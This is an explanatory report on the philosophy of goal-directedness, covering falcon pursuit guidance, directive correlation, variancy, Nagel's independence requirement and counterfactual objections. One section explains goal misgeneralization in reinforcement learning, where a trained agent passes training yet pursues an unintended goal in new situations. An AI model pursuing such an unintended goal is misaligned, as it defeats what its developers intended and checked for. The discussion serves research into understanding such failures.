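# Goal-directedness as robust persistence and the robustness of evidence for goals

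## What is claimed when a system is said to have a goal?

A goal is an outcome towards which a system steers its behaviour. Biologists ascribe goals to migrating salmon and to kidneys, engineers to thermostats and guided missiles, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) to programs that learned from experience how to act. Philosophers began to write about the subject in earnest in the 1940s, partly because self-regulating devices had become familiar in industry and war (Tugby, 2024, *The property of goal-directedness*). A heat-seeking missile that gets past obstacles on its way to a target behaves much like a hunting falcon, and philosophers wanted to know what the two have in common.

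Saying that a system has a goal raises the questions of what about the system gives it that goal and how an observer can tell that it has that goal rather than another. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, criticises Ernest Nagel for conflating these questions. The way people usually tell whether a process has a goal is at best a fallible guide to what gives it one. Writers use "robust" in answering both questions, but mean something different by it in each case.

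### A falcon in pursuit

Tugby's example is a falcon in a grassy field. Wherever the falcon starts, it flies towards any nearby prey. If the prey moves or an obstacle is in the way, the falcon changes course and carries on.

Brighton, Chapman and colleagues (2021) recorded flights of this kind in detail in *Attack behaviour in naive gyrfalcons is modelled by the same guidance law*. They flew captive-bred gyrfalcons, the largest falcons, at a remotely piloted model aircraft that carried food on its back. The birds had never chased a target in the air, apart from one flight at a swung lure just beforehand. The pilot launched the aircraft about 20 metres upwind as the bird took off, and put it through a series of evasive turns if the bird did not catch it at once. The team analysed ten dashes of 3 to 7 seconds and ten chases of 18 to 223 seconds.

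The birds' steering fits a simple rule. At any moment a straight line runs from the falcon to its target. If the direction of that line holds still while the gap shrinks, the two are on course to meet and the falcon has no need to turn. If the target swerves, the line begins to swing, and the falcon turns at a rate proportional to the swing:

$$\text{turn rate} = N \times \text{rate at which the line of sight rotates}$$

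Engineers call this rule proportional navigation, and Brighton and Taylor point out in *Hawks steer attacks using a guidance system tuned for close pursuit* (2019) that homing missiles use it too. The median value of *N* was 1.2 for the gyrfalcons and 2.8 for a group of experienced peregrines. So when the line of sight swings by 10 degrees a second, a typical gyrfalcon turns at 12 degrees a second and a typical peregrine at 28. The rule reproduced at least the closing seconds of 18 of the 20 gyrfalcon flights, with an average error of no more than 1 per cent of the distance flown.

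The gyrfalcons flew over open moorland with no obstacles. Evidence about obstacles comes from another raptor, the Harris' hawk. In *Obstacle avoidance in aerial pursuit*, Brighton, Kempton and colleagues used high-speed motion capture to track hawks as they chased a manoeuvring target past obstacles. The hawks appeared to keep to their usual pursuit rule and, when they came near an obstacle, to add one correction that reset their heading to clear it by about a wing's length.

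An *end* is any state or outcome that a system might reach or maintain, whether or not it is the system's goal. A gyrfalcon that seizes the model aircraft reaches at least two ends, getting food and landing on a moor in Northumberland. An end can also be a condition that a system holds steady, such as a body temperature of 37°C.

A *goal attribution* is a claim that a particular system has a particular goal. Okasha gives such claims the form "the goal of x is y", where x is usually a behaviour or a process and sometimes a whole organism. Such a claim goes beyond describing what happened. If we see a bird come down on a moor, it would be odd to conclude from that alone that it had set out to land there.

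A *perturbation* is a change in the system or its surroundings that would stop the system from reaching an end unless the system compensated. If the prey is flying at 10 metres a second and turns at a right angle, one second later it is about 14 metres from where it would have been. The turn is a perturbation because a falcon that kept flying towards the original point would miss. A cloud that crosses the sun at the same moment is not a perturbation if the falcon can ignore it and still make the catch. Whether a change is a perturbation also depends on the end, so the prey's turn would not be one if the end were landing somewhere on the moor.

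The *perturbation range* is the set of perturbations and starting conditions over which someone claims that the system would still succeed. Tugby includes this limit in his definition of persistence, which requires a system to compensate for disturbances "within a certain range". The limit is needed because no falcon can overcome every gust or obstacle. In the gyrfalcon trials, the range covered launches from about 20 metres, winds gusting at 4 to 7 metres a second, and whatever turns the pilot could manage, but not woodland. Harris' hawks are skilled at flying among obstacles, but they steer by a somewhat different rule, so their skill doesn't show that gyrfalcons would succeed in woodland. The trials also don't provide a success rate within the range, because the team set aside three flights in which the bird never reached the aircraft. That was suitable for a study of steering, but a success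 rate would have to include those flights.

### Two statements about the same bird

From all this, an observer might conclude that the falcon would reach its prey under many disturbances. The prey's turns, the wind and the starting distance vary, while the system and the end it reaches stay the same. This claim is about the bird, and it could be true of a falcon that nobody had ever watched.

An observer might also say that several kinds of observation support the claim that the falcon is after prey. Here the method of observation varies while the claim stays the same. Satellite loggers on the gyrfalcons and the aircraft recorded the steering, and a camera recorded the moment of contact. For wild gyrfalcons there are also diet records. Brighton and colleagues cite a compilation of 17 studies and 66,726 prey items in which ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, made up 74 per cent of the catch on average.

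Each of these sources can mislead, though not in the same way. The loggers typically placed bird and aircraft some 5 metres apart at the instant when the video showed them meeting, and the team dropped eight flights because the discrepancy was too large. But a fault in a satellite receiver has no way of adding ptarmigan to a diet survey. (The team was not testing what gyrfalcons hunt for. It took that for granted, and brought in the diet records to help explain why *N* is so low: a bird that turns gently will tend to stay behind a fast grouse until the grouse tires.)

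Closer observation can also remove the support for a goal attribution. *Raptors avoid the confusion effect by targeting fixed points* studies hawks that attack dense swarms of bats. The researchers first assumed that each hawk steers after the particular bat it tries to grab, and on that assumption proportional navigation fitted 62 attacks better than the other simple rule they tried. They then tested whether the bat's movements had influenced the hawk's steering before the grab, and found no evidence that they had. A hawk that tries to grab one bat may have been flying at a fixed point in the swarm all along. The claim that the hawk was pursuing that bat lost its support, although the hawks' behaviour had not changed.

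The word "robust" fits both statements. In one familiar sense, a robust system keeps working under disturbance, as opposed to a fragile or brittle one. Nickles, in *Dynamic Robustness and Design in Nature and Artifact*, discusses this sense for both natural and artificial systems. A falcon that stays on course for its prey from many starting points and despite a wide range of perturbations shows *robust persistence*.

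Philosophers of science use "robust" differently. In *Robustness and Reality*, Eronen counts a thing as robust insofar as scientists can detect, measure, produce or derive it, or use it to explain other things, in a variety of independent ways. He treats this as a criterion for when there are good grounds to believe the thing is real. Robustness can therefore grow over time. Physicists can measure and produce electrons in far more ways today than in the days of Thomson and Rutherford, so they have a far stronger justification for believing in electrons, though electrons have presumably not changed. Applied to goals, this is *evidential robustness*, which means agreement on a claim among methods that are unlikely to be wrong together.

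The word "robustness" has other uses too. Calcott (2011), in *Wimsatt and the robustness family*, finds three distinct conceptions of robustness in a single book by William Wimsatt, the philosopher whose account Eronen develops.

### Agents that learn from reward

Confusing the two statements does little harm with falcons, because hardly anyone doubts what falcons hunt for. But it is often reasonable to doubt what a *trained agent's* goal is, because of how training works. A trained agent is a system whose rule for choosing actions was produced by machine learning rather than written by a programmer.

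The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, written $\pi(\mathbf{u} \mid \mathbf{x})$. Given a state **x**, the policy supplies an action **u** or a probability for each available action. In reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state, acts, and then observes the next state and a *reward*, a number that indicates how well it is doing. Over many such steps, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. Training takes place in a set of *training situations*, such as the mazes or game levels that the developers provide.

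Textbooks commonly describe the reward as the agent's goal. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* says the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent", and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the agent's goal is to choose a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. This works as a definition of the task, since the reward determines what counts as doing well, but it is less reliable as a description of the trained agent. The training algorithm uses the reward to favour some policies over others. The resulting policy is a mapping from states to actions, and nothing in that definition requires the mapping to contain or refer to the reward. *Reinforcement Learning* also describes an agent that computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with an internal goal, but that is a further assumption about how the agent is built.

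*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 training mazes, the reward is 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it. If the cheese is in the corner every time, a policy that heads for the cheese and a policy that heads for the corner both average 1.00, so the reward gives no basis for preferring either.

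If the cheese is somewhere other than the corner in ten of the mazes, the cheese-seeking policy still averages 1.00, while the corner-seeking policy drops to 0.99, provided it never runs into the cheese by accident. In practice, training seldom finds the best policy. If it can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best score, it can stop at either of these. Yet in new mazes where the cheese is in the corner only one time in twenty, the cheese-seeking policy would average 1.00 and the corner-seeking policy 0.05.

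Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training may fall short of the best possible score by some margin. If the share of training situations in which the two goals call for different behavior is no larger than that margin, some policy passes training and then, in new situations, pursues the unintended goal as well as any policy could, at the expense of the intended one. The theorem shows only that such a policy can pass, not how often training produces one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the frequency depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of a given model and algorithm to learn some patterns more readily than others.

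The reward in the mouse example contains no mistake, since it is given only for cheese. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) observes more generally that, even with a correct specification, a learning system may coherently pursue an unintended goal that agreed with the specification during training. Much earlier, writers on goals had noticed a similar gap between a maker's purpose and a device's behaviour. Tugby cites a 1950 remark by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, pioneers in the study of self-regulating machines, that a weapon might turn out, against its designer's intentions, to be organised in a way that directs it at innocent victims.

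To learn which end an agent came to pursue, researchers have to study the agent as well as the reward. They might change the maze's walls and starting points and watch whether the agent keeps arriving at the same end. They might also compare its choices in new mazes with what they can find out about its internal workings, and ask whether both point to the same goal. Either result could lead them to call the goal robust, so the claim that an agent "robustly pursues" some end could mean that it would reach that end under many perturbations, or that several kinds of evidence agree that the end is its goal. The technical literature does not always make clear which is meant. Langosco and colleagues ask when models will learn "robust goals", while Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply the word to training methods that keep an agent from pursuing the wrong goal.

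## How did Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel define goal-directedness?

Modern definitions of goal-directedness derive from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), in which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that scientists had been wrong to give up the concept of purpose. Teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had fallen into disrepute chiefly because people took it to imply a cause that comes after its effect. On that reading, a falcon turns because of a future catch that may never happen.

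The paper grew out of war work. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes how Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of *negative feedback*. A system with negative feedback acts to shrink the gap between its present state and some other state, and the size of the remaining gap controls what it does next. Examples include a torpedo that homes in on its target and the gyrfalcon, whose turns depend on how fast its line of sight to the prey is swinging. In this account, no cause lies in the future, because the gap that drives each correction already exists.

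Feedback doesn't guarantee success. Suppose a machine corrects its heading once a second, by a fixed multiple *k* of the error it has just measured. The error left after each correction is

$$e_{n+1} = (1-k)\,e_n$$

With *k* = 0.5, an error of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. With *k* = 2.5, the machine overshoots by more each time, with errors of 8, −12, 18 and −27, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this kind of failure and compared it to that of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more as the glass nears the mouth.

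They counted behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", though they conceded that "may be interpreted" was vague. A clock's behaviour is orderly but not purposeful, because it doesn't move towards a final condition, even though the clockmaker had a purpose. They declined to discuss causality, and held that purposefulness in their sense was independent of it.

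Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to replace "may be interpreted" with causal conditions that a system either meets or fails. Tugby explains that all three wanted to describe goal-directed behaviour without words such as "goal", "aim" or "intention". They could not appeal to what a designer had in mind, because that would explain one purposive notion by another. Nor did they appeal to natural selection. They wanted having a goal to be a fact about how a system is currently organised, so that even a device that came together by accident could have one. Tugby writes in *Teleology* that it follows from Nagel's view that scientists are entitled to talk of goals but could in principle do without such talk.

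### Directive correlation

Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) starts from the idea that a response can be appropriate. Whether it is depends on what prompted it, on the situation in which it occurs and on the outcome in question. Wallenmaier (1973), in *An Explication of the Physiological Concept of Function*, quotes Sommerhoff's full definition, which arranges these factors at three successive times, $t_0$, $t_1$ and $t_2$:

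- $CV_{t_0}$, the *coenetic variable*, is an earlier event or state that influences both the response and the situation.
- $R_{t_1}$ is the response.
- $E_{t_1}$ is the situation in which the response occurs, at the same moment.
- $G_{t_2}$, the *focal condition*, is the later outcome.

Sommerhoff calls *R* *directively correlated* with *E*, with respect to *G*, if two things are true. First, *CV* has a set of possible values, and changing it from one to another would change both *R* and *E*. Second, the resulting values of *R* and *E* would together cause *G* if they came from the same value of *CV*, but not if they came from different ones.

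One of the examples is an anti-aircraft gun, and invented numbers can show how the definition applies. Suppose an aircraft crosses in front of the gun at 100, 150 or 200 metres a second. At $t_0$ it passes a landmark, and the gun's instruments measure the aircraft's speed. The gun fires one second later, at $t_1$. The shell takes two more seconds to reach the aircraft's path, so at $t_2$ the aircraft is 300, 450 or 600 metres past the landmark.

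The aircraft's speed is the coenetic variable. It fixes *E*, where the aircraft is and how fast it is moving when the gun fires, and through the instruments it also fixes *R*, the point at which the gun aims. The focal condition *G* is a hit. There are nine ways to combine a speed with an aim:

| Speed of aircraft | Gun aims at 300 m | Gun aims at 450 m | Gun aims at 600 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m/s | hit | misses by 150 m | misses by 300 m |
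| 150 m/s | misses by 150 m | hit | misses by 150 m |
| 200 m/s | misses by 300 m | misses by 150 m | hit |

Only the three matched pairs produce a hit, as the second condition requires. The first condition holds if the instruments would have moved the aim to 300 metres for the slow aircraft and to 600 metres for the fast one.

Suppose that the aircraft flies at 150 metres a second and the gun brings it down. A gun rusted in place, pointing at 450 metres, would have brought it down too. The two guns differ in what would have happened at the other speeds. A gun that swung about at random would also fail the first condition, because its aim would not depend on the aircraft's speed. Directive correlation is therefore a claim about possibilities, most of which never occur, and one hit is not enough to establish it.

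The situation *E* can be inside the system. Wallenmaier gives a physiological example in which the coenetic variable is a rise in the temperature of the surroundings. The rise tends to warm the inside of the body (*E*) and also makes the organism perspire more (*R*), and together these effects leave the internal temperature normal (*G*). *E* must be something for the response to match, and both must have a common cause, just as a swerve by the prey changes both where the prey is heading and how the falcon turns.

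Sommerhoff put no restriction on what *G* may be, but the second condition rules out some candidates. A hot gun barrel cannot serve as *G*, because it heats up whether the aim is right or wrong. But the condition cannot separate two outcomes that always occur together. If every aircraft that is hit also crashes, the crash qualifies as *G* just as the hit does.

Wallenmaier objects that the definition leaves no room for chance. A gun that hit only four times in five with the correct aim would not qualify, since the matched pairs would not always cause a hit. The same problem arises in bodies, where many signals travel as hormones in the blood, which are very likely but not certain to reach their target. Wallenmaier also objects that the definition is all-or-nothing, so a system that copes with two values of a disturbance counts the same as one that copes with twenty-five. In this report's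 terms, Sommerhoff's definition includes a perturbation range, the set of values of *CV*, but doesn't require the range to be wide.

### Variancy

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the Cambridge philosopher Braithwaite started instead with a causal chain, a sequence of events within a system that leads to some final event. The chain depends on the system's starting state and on the *field conditions*, the circumstances around the system that affect what happens in it. If the field conditions change, the same starting state may lead to a different chain, and only some chains end in the goal.

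The *variancy* is the set of field conditions under which the chain does end in the goal. If *c*(*e*, *f*) stands for the chain that runs from starting state *e* under field conditions *f*, and *G* for the goal, then

$$V = \{\, f : c(e, f) \text{ ends in } G \,\}$$

Behaviour is *plastic*, in Braithwaite's sense, if *V* has more than one member. In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Kodaj (2023) builds on an earlier statement of the idea from 1947 and illustrates it with a rat that finds its way to food at the centre of a maze.

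Suppose that only two passages lead to the food, one on the west and one on the east, and that either may be open or blocked. One rat tries the west passage first and goes round to the east if the west is blocked, so it gets the food in three of the four possible mazes. A second rat knows only the west passage and sits down if that is blocked, so it gets the food in two. Those two mazes differ only in whether the east passage is open, and the second rat never goes near it. If we count only differences that affect the rat's journey, the second rat has one favourable condition (the west passage is open), whereas counting both mazes would seem to make it plastic. The first rat has two favourable conditions, because it also succeeds when the west passage is blocked and the east is open.

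Andrew Woodfield, a later critic, argued that the count of favourable starting states can be inflated. If a hopeless rat happens to reach its food from only one starting state, it will still reach it after a single molecule in that state is moved. That makes two favourable starting states, and moving other molecules gives as many more as we like. Kodaj replies that we should describe the end state and the activity that leads to it at the same level of detail. If we separate starting states molecule by molecule, we should separate end states in the same way, and then the rat no longer reaches a single end from all of them. Another reply is to count only perturbations that the rat has to overcome, which excludes a displaced molecule because it would not have kept the rat from its food.

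How far a variancy extends is a fact about the system, separate from how anyone learns it. People learn it mainly by deduction or induction. An engineer who understands a missile's circuits and the laws of flight can deduce which gusts the missile will withstand, including gusts it will never meet. No one can yet do that for a rat, so an experimenter has to run the rat under various conditions, see where it succeeds, and infer that it will succeed under similar ones.

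A larger maze shows the difference between the rat's variancy and an experimenter's evidence about it. If ten passages may each be open or blocked, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible mazes. Suppose the rat reaches its food in all but ten of them. An experimenter who tries twenty mazes at random has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing only successes, and could then wrongly conclude that the rat always gets through. Another hundred trials would give the experimenter better evidence, but the variancy would still have 1,014 members, provided that the rat learned nothing during the trials.

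Tugby reports a remark by the philosopher Israel Scheffler that bears on this. Scheffler held that, on a theory like Braithwaite's, we can ascribe a goal to a type of system only after seeing how similar behaviour has turned out in the past. His remark concerns the grounds for the ascription, since the variancy itself may include conditions that no one has observed. (Scheffler also asked what such theories could do with behaviour that seldom or never succeeds, which is a separate difficulty.)

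### Compensation inside the system

Nagel, an American philosopher of science, acknowledged a heavy debt to Sommerhoff. But his definition in *The Structure of Science* (1961) centers on the system's internal parts, which play little role in the previous two definitions. He used a few *state variables* to describe the condition of these parts. Only some combinations of their values keep the system in a certain state *G*.

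Wallenmaier describes the scheme for a system with three variables, *A*, *B* and *C*. Each variable has a range of values that are physically possible for its part of the system. A *primary variation* takes the system out of *G*, and an *adaptive variation* brings it back. Within some period, every primary variation is followed by an adaptive one. Also, for each value of *A* in a certain range, exactly one pair of values, one from a range of *B* and one from a range of *C*, keeps the system in *G*.

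*Goal-directed systems and the good*, by Bedau, describes one of the standard examples, the system that keeps the concentration of water in a mammal's blood near 90 per cent. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the concentration rises or falls, both rates change to bring it back.

Let *A* be the water that the blood gains from drinking, less what it loses through perspiration. Let *B* be the rate at which the kidneys remove water and *C* the rate at which the muscles release it. The amount of water in the blood holds steady when *A* + *C* = *B*. With invented figures, in millilitres a minute:

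| Condition of the animal | *A*: net gain | *B*: kidneys remove | *C*: muscles release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has just drunk | +5 | 6 | 1 |
| At rest | +1 | 3 | 2 |
| Perspiring | −3 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose the animal is at rest and then drinks. *A* rises from 1 to 5, while *B* and *C* are still at 3 and 2, so the blood gains 4 millilitres a minute. This is the primary variation. The kidneys then speed up to 6 and the muscles slow down to 1, and the gain stops. If the adjustment takes ten minutes, the blood gains 40 millilitres. In an animal with 5 litres of blood, that would raise the concentration from 90 to about 90.1 per cent, and the kidneys would have to work a little harder for a while to clear the surplus. Real systems hover around the state they maintain, and Bedau notes that accounts of this type require no more than that.

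Nagel added that the variables must be *independent*. Within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. In the example, each variable has three values, which gives 27 combinations, all physically possible. Kidneys could go on removing only 1 millilitre a minute in an animal that had just drunk, and in a sick animal they might. Only three of the 27 combinations keep the amount of water steady, one for each value of *A*. The healthy animal moves from one of these three to another, although nothing about kidneys or muscles as such prevents the other 24. This needs an explanation, which lies in how the animal's parts are connected.

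Body temperature fits the same pattern. The surroundings may be warm or cold, and a person may perspire a little or a lot, or shiver. A person can perspire heavily in the cold, as happens with some fevers. In a healthy person, heat loss and heat production vary with conditions so that body temperature stays near 37°C.

### A marble in a bowl

The independence requirement was meant to keep systems like a marble in a round bowl from counting as goal-directed. The marble seems plastic, because it comes to rest at the bottom from many starting points, and persistent, because it returns after any push that doesn't send it over the rim. Yet hardly anyone would say that it has the goal of being at the bottom. A pendulum that settles after a gust of wind raises the same difficulty, as does almost anything that returns to equilibrium. Bedau reports that Nagel saw that if all these systems had goals,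 almost every process would have one, and the concept would be useless.

The requirement is meant to exclude the marble in the following way. Take a marble that weighs 5 grams. When it is 10 degrees up the side of a round bowl, measured from the bowl's centre of curvature, the pull of gravity along the surface is

$$mg\sin\theta = 0.005 \times 9.81 \times \sin 10^\circ \approx 0.0085 \text{ newtons}$$

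The pull on the marble is about 0.0168 newtons at 20 degrees and about 0.0245 newtons at 30 degrees. If we treat displacement and pull as two variables with three values each, there are nine conceivable combinations, but only three can occur. A marble at 10 degrees, for example, cannot be subject to the pull that occurs at 30 degrees. Because the two variables are not independent, there is no matching for the system to achieve. In the animal's case, by contrast, 24 of the 27 combinations were possible but did not occur.

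This works in the simplest case of a marble and a bowl, but Bedau shows that it doesn't work in general, and that much depends on which variables must be independent. If the rule is only that at least two independent variables must affect the system, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band satisfies it, because the band's length changes with air temperature, which is independent of gravity. But unpredictable changes in length don't give a pendulum a goal, and most real pendulums undergo some change of this kind.

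A stricter rule would require two independent forces that restore the system to its state. The pendulum with the rubber band would fail because the band doesn't restore anything, while the kidneys and muscles would pass. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it would also pass, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. The rule could also require the restoring forces to be coordinated with each other, but this would exclude the animal too, because its kidneys and muscles each respond to the concentration of water in the blood and not directly to each other.

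If the requirement is applied to the disturbance and the response, no persistent system can meet it, because a system that compensates for disturbances has responses that depend on them. A healthy animal fails, for example, because its kidneys reliably speed up when it drinks. Applying the requirement this way may still seem more natural, since it excludes all these pendulums and is close to how the requirement worked in the example of the blood.

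Nagel answered this objection in his 1977 paper "Teleology Revisited" by distinguishing dependence that follows from the laws of nature from dependence that exists because of how the system is put together. His example was the Watt governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. The spread of the arms depends on the engine's speed while the governor is attached, but without it any speed is compatible with any spread. The governor therefore meets Nagel's revised requirement, under which the variables need only be independent apart from the connection that the system itself provides.

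Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble. Its return depends on the shape of the bowl as well as the laws of nature. If someone smashes the bowl or slices off its sides, a push no longer meets an opposing force. So the marble passes the revised requirement for the same reason the engine does.

The governor and the marble still differ. One can disconnect a governor from its engine and leave both in working order, each able to take any of its usual values. The bowl has no such link between a part that registers the disturbance and a part that responds to it, because the marble's position on the slope does both. Bedau rejects one kind of requirement that might build this difference into the definition, namely that the causal route from disturbance to response be complex or indirect. He imagines a pendulum with an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and a rubber band whose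 temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. However indirect the causal route becomes, the pendulum still has no goal. The example counts against requiring complexity alone. It is less clear that it counts against requiring a separate part that registers the disturbance, since the traffic on the bridge carries no information about where the pendulum is.

Rosenblueth and colleagues had already made a distinction that excludes the marble, though for another reason. They called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and they allowed only active behaviour to be purposeful. When someone pushes a marble up the side of a bowl, that person supplies the energy that brings it back, so its return is passive. An animal's kidneys run on energy the animal has stored. But they also classed the soaring flight of birds as passive, because a soaring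 bird controls energy that stays outside it. It would follow that a hawk riding a rising air current towards its prey has no goal while it soars.

Kodaj instead denies that the marble is persistent. If we fix barriers to the inside of the bowl, so that it resembles a maze, the marble gets stuck, whereas a rat in a maze would go round a barrier or climb over it. This difference is real, but it depends on the range of perturbations we consider. The marble returns after every push that keeps it within the rim, and fails only when we add barriers. The rat also fails if every passage is sealed, and a Watt governor has no other way to slow the engine if the valve jams. Failure at some barrier therefore can't show that a system has no goal. The barriers do show that the marble compensates for only one kind of perturbation, while the rat compensates for several. That is a reason to deny the marble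 robust persistence, which requires a wide range, but neither this comparison nor any of the three definitions settles how wide the range must be.

Bedau concludes that no condition on causes is enough, because the marble's return has no value for anything, whereas an animal benefits from keeping the water in its blood steady. He argues that if the marble and bowl were part of a creature's organ of balance, they would belong to a goal-directed system, even though the marble rolled exactly as before. Kodaj objects to the link with value, partly because people can pursue worthless ends. A man may set out to count the blades of grass in his garden for no particular reason, and counting them is still his goal. But the man has a mind, so the example may not persuade a reader who thinks that minds are a special case. If Bedau is right, goals cannot be defined in purely causal terms unless value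 can also be explained in those terms.

### Plasticity and persistence

Some of the disagreement about the marble is verbal, because writers define "plasticity" and "persistence" differently. Braithwaite defines plasticity as success under more than one set of field conditions, which may include obstacles. In the 1977 paper, Nagel used "plasticity" for the ability to reach an end by alternative paths or from different starting positions, and "persistence" for the ability to adjust when something threatens to prevent the end. A rat that goes round a blocked passage is plastic in Braithwaite's sense, and both plastic and persistent in Nagel's.

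Bedau restates Nagel's terms as a balance of forces. Behaviour is persistent if restoring forces eventually balance the forces that deflect the system, and plastic if the restoring forces can vary in strength and direction. The marble's behaviour is clearly both. Kodaj defines persistence as a disposition to correct course when obstacles arise, and by this definition the marble isn't persistent. So they can agree about everything the marble does and still disagree about whether it is persistent, because they define the word differently.

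In this report, *persistence* means compensating for perturbations to stay on course for an end, and *plasticity* means reaching the same end from different starting points or by different routes. These definitions, which are close to Nagel's later ones, imply that the marble shows persistence when pushed but not when blocked by a barrier.

The accounts differ in what they vary, in what they hold fixed, and in how much they require of the system's interior:

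| Account | What varies | What stays fixed | What the system must have inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sommerhoff (1950) | An earlier event, and with it both the response and the situation | The later outcome *G* | Some connection that makes the response vary with the earlier event |
| Braithwaite (1953) | The field conditions | The starting state and the kind of final event | A causal chain that ends in the goal, by any mechanism |
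| Nagel (1961, 1977) | The values of the state variables | The state *G* | Parts that could vary independently but whose changes compensate for one another |

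## Does persistence toward an end show that the end is the goal?

Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel all defined having a goal as some kind of persistence. From the late 1950s, critics such as Scheffler, Woodfield, Lowell Nissen and Douglas Ehring raised two sorts of objection. Some objected to the definition, on the grounds that a system can have a goal without persisting towards it, or persist towards something that is not its goal. Others objected to the evidence, because the same behaviour may fit several goals, so an observer cannot tell from it which one the system has. Someone who thinks that goals are brain states will reject the definition, but may still regard persistence as good evidence of a goal.

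### Searching for something that does not exist

Nissen calls theories like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories, because they seem not to allow for failure. Tugby gives the example of a homing missile that misses because its target releases decoys. Destroying the target was surely still the missile's goal.

The difficulty grows when the object of the goal doesn't exist. Scientists may search for a chemical element that doesn't exist, and in an example from Okasha, a salmon may be heading for a home stream that has dried up. No route leads to a nonexistent element, so the search cannot be plastic. Definitions based on negative feedback face a further problem, because they describe a system that steers by signals from its target, and a nonexistent target sends none.

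The best reply is to ask what the system would have done in other circumstances. Scheffler imagined a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at a door that never opens. Woodfield observed that a follower of Braithwaite could say the dog would have left if the door had opened, so leaving was its goal. Sommerhoff's definition already has this form, since it concerns where the gun would have aimed at other speeds. The missile would have hit its target if there had been no decoys, and the salmon would have reached its stream if the water had still been running.

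The missing element is harder to deal with. If the laws of physics rule it out, supposing that it exists means supposing different laws, and it's unclear what the scientists would do in such a world. We could ask instead what would make them stop searching. They would stop if a sample gave all the readings they expected. But a clever fake would give the same readings, so this version of the reply can't distinguish finding the element from finding something that passes for it.

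### Goals that vanish when pursuit begins

The appeal to what would have happened has its own weakness, which Tugby shows with another of Scheffler's examples, a cat crouching in front of a mousehole. Suppose the cat is after a mouse, but its owner would offer it salmon, which it prefers, the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would forget the mouse, so "If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have caught it" is false, although catching a mouse was the cat's goal all along. The same problem arises with the dog in the cave. If it is freezing outside, the dog may feel the cold on its nose when the door opens and decide to stay in.

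Nissen had made the same point against Nagel with human examples. A man may have the goal of unlocking a door even if he would give up at the sight of an intimidating lock, or of lifting a heavy weight even if he would pull a muscle as soon as he tried. Okasha adds that people often pursue a goal fleetingly and then turn to something else, so persistence is hardly what their goals have in common. Braithwaite and Nagel held that persistence comes in degrees, which allows the reply that a man who gives up easily has a little of it, but this reply doesn't cover a man who would give up at once.

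Philosophers later met the same problem when they tried to define dispositions such as fragility. C. B. Martin described a live electrical wire attached to a device that cuts the power whenever a conductor touches it. The wire is live, yet no current would flow if something touched it. David Lewis's remedy was to suppose that the object keeps the relevant internal properties for as long as the process takes. Tugby applies this to the cat. If a mouse appeared, and the cat's brain and body stayed in the relevant state for long enough, the cat would catch the mouse. This rules out interference from the salmon, which works by changing the cat's state.

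Outside interference can stop something from reaching its goal without changing the goal. A pile of uranium above a certain mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods placed in the pile absorb the radiation and stop the reaction without changing the uranium. Similarly, a bird of prey might live among animals whose odd shadows confuse it at the last moment, so that it fails to kill even though nothing inside it has changed and its goal is still to kill.

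### "Unless something prevents it"

An obvious remedy is to add that the behaviour would have ended in the goal if nothing had got in the way and nothing needed had been missing. Woodfield wrote out a proviso of this kind on Braithwaite's behalf.

Tugby considers two ways to define an obstacle and finds neither satisfactory. One is to list everything that could frustrate the cat, such as salmon, shadows, a wet floor or a faster mouse, but the list would never end. The other is to define an obstacle as anything that prevents the outcome. The claim then amounts to "the cat would catch the mouse unless something made it not catch the mouse", which is true whatever the cat is like. In the same way, a brick in a garden would travel to the Moon unless something, such as its lack of an engine, prevented it. If truths of this kind were enough for a goal, the brick would have the goal of reaching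 the Moon and every other destination.

Saying that the system would succeed in ideal conditions is no better. Tugby points out that we need some idea of the dog's goal before we can say which conditions are ideal. The frost outside the cave is an obstacle if the dog's goal is to leave, but if its goal is to stay warm, it succeeds when it feels the frost and stays inside.

We can avoid both emptiness and circularity by fixing the perturbation range beforehand, in terms that mention neither goals nor success. For the dog, we might specify that the door opens by at least half a metre, that the temperature outside is between 5 and 25 degrees, and that there is no food in the cave. The claim that the dog would leave under all these conditions could be false, so it isn't empty. But it is only a claim about persistence over that range. To turn it into a definition of the dog's goal, we would also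 have to explain why these conditions, and not a range that includes frost, determine what the goal is.

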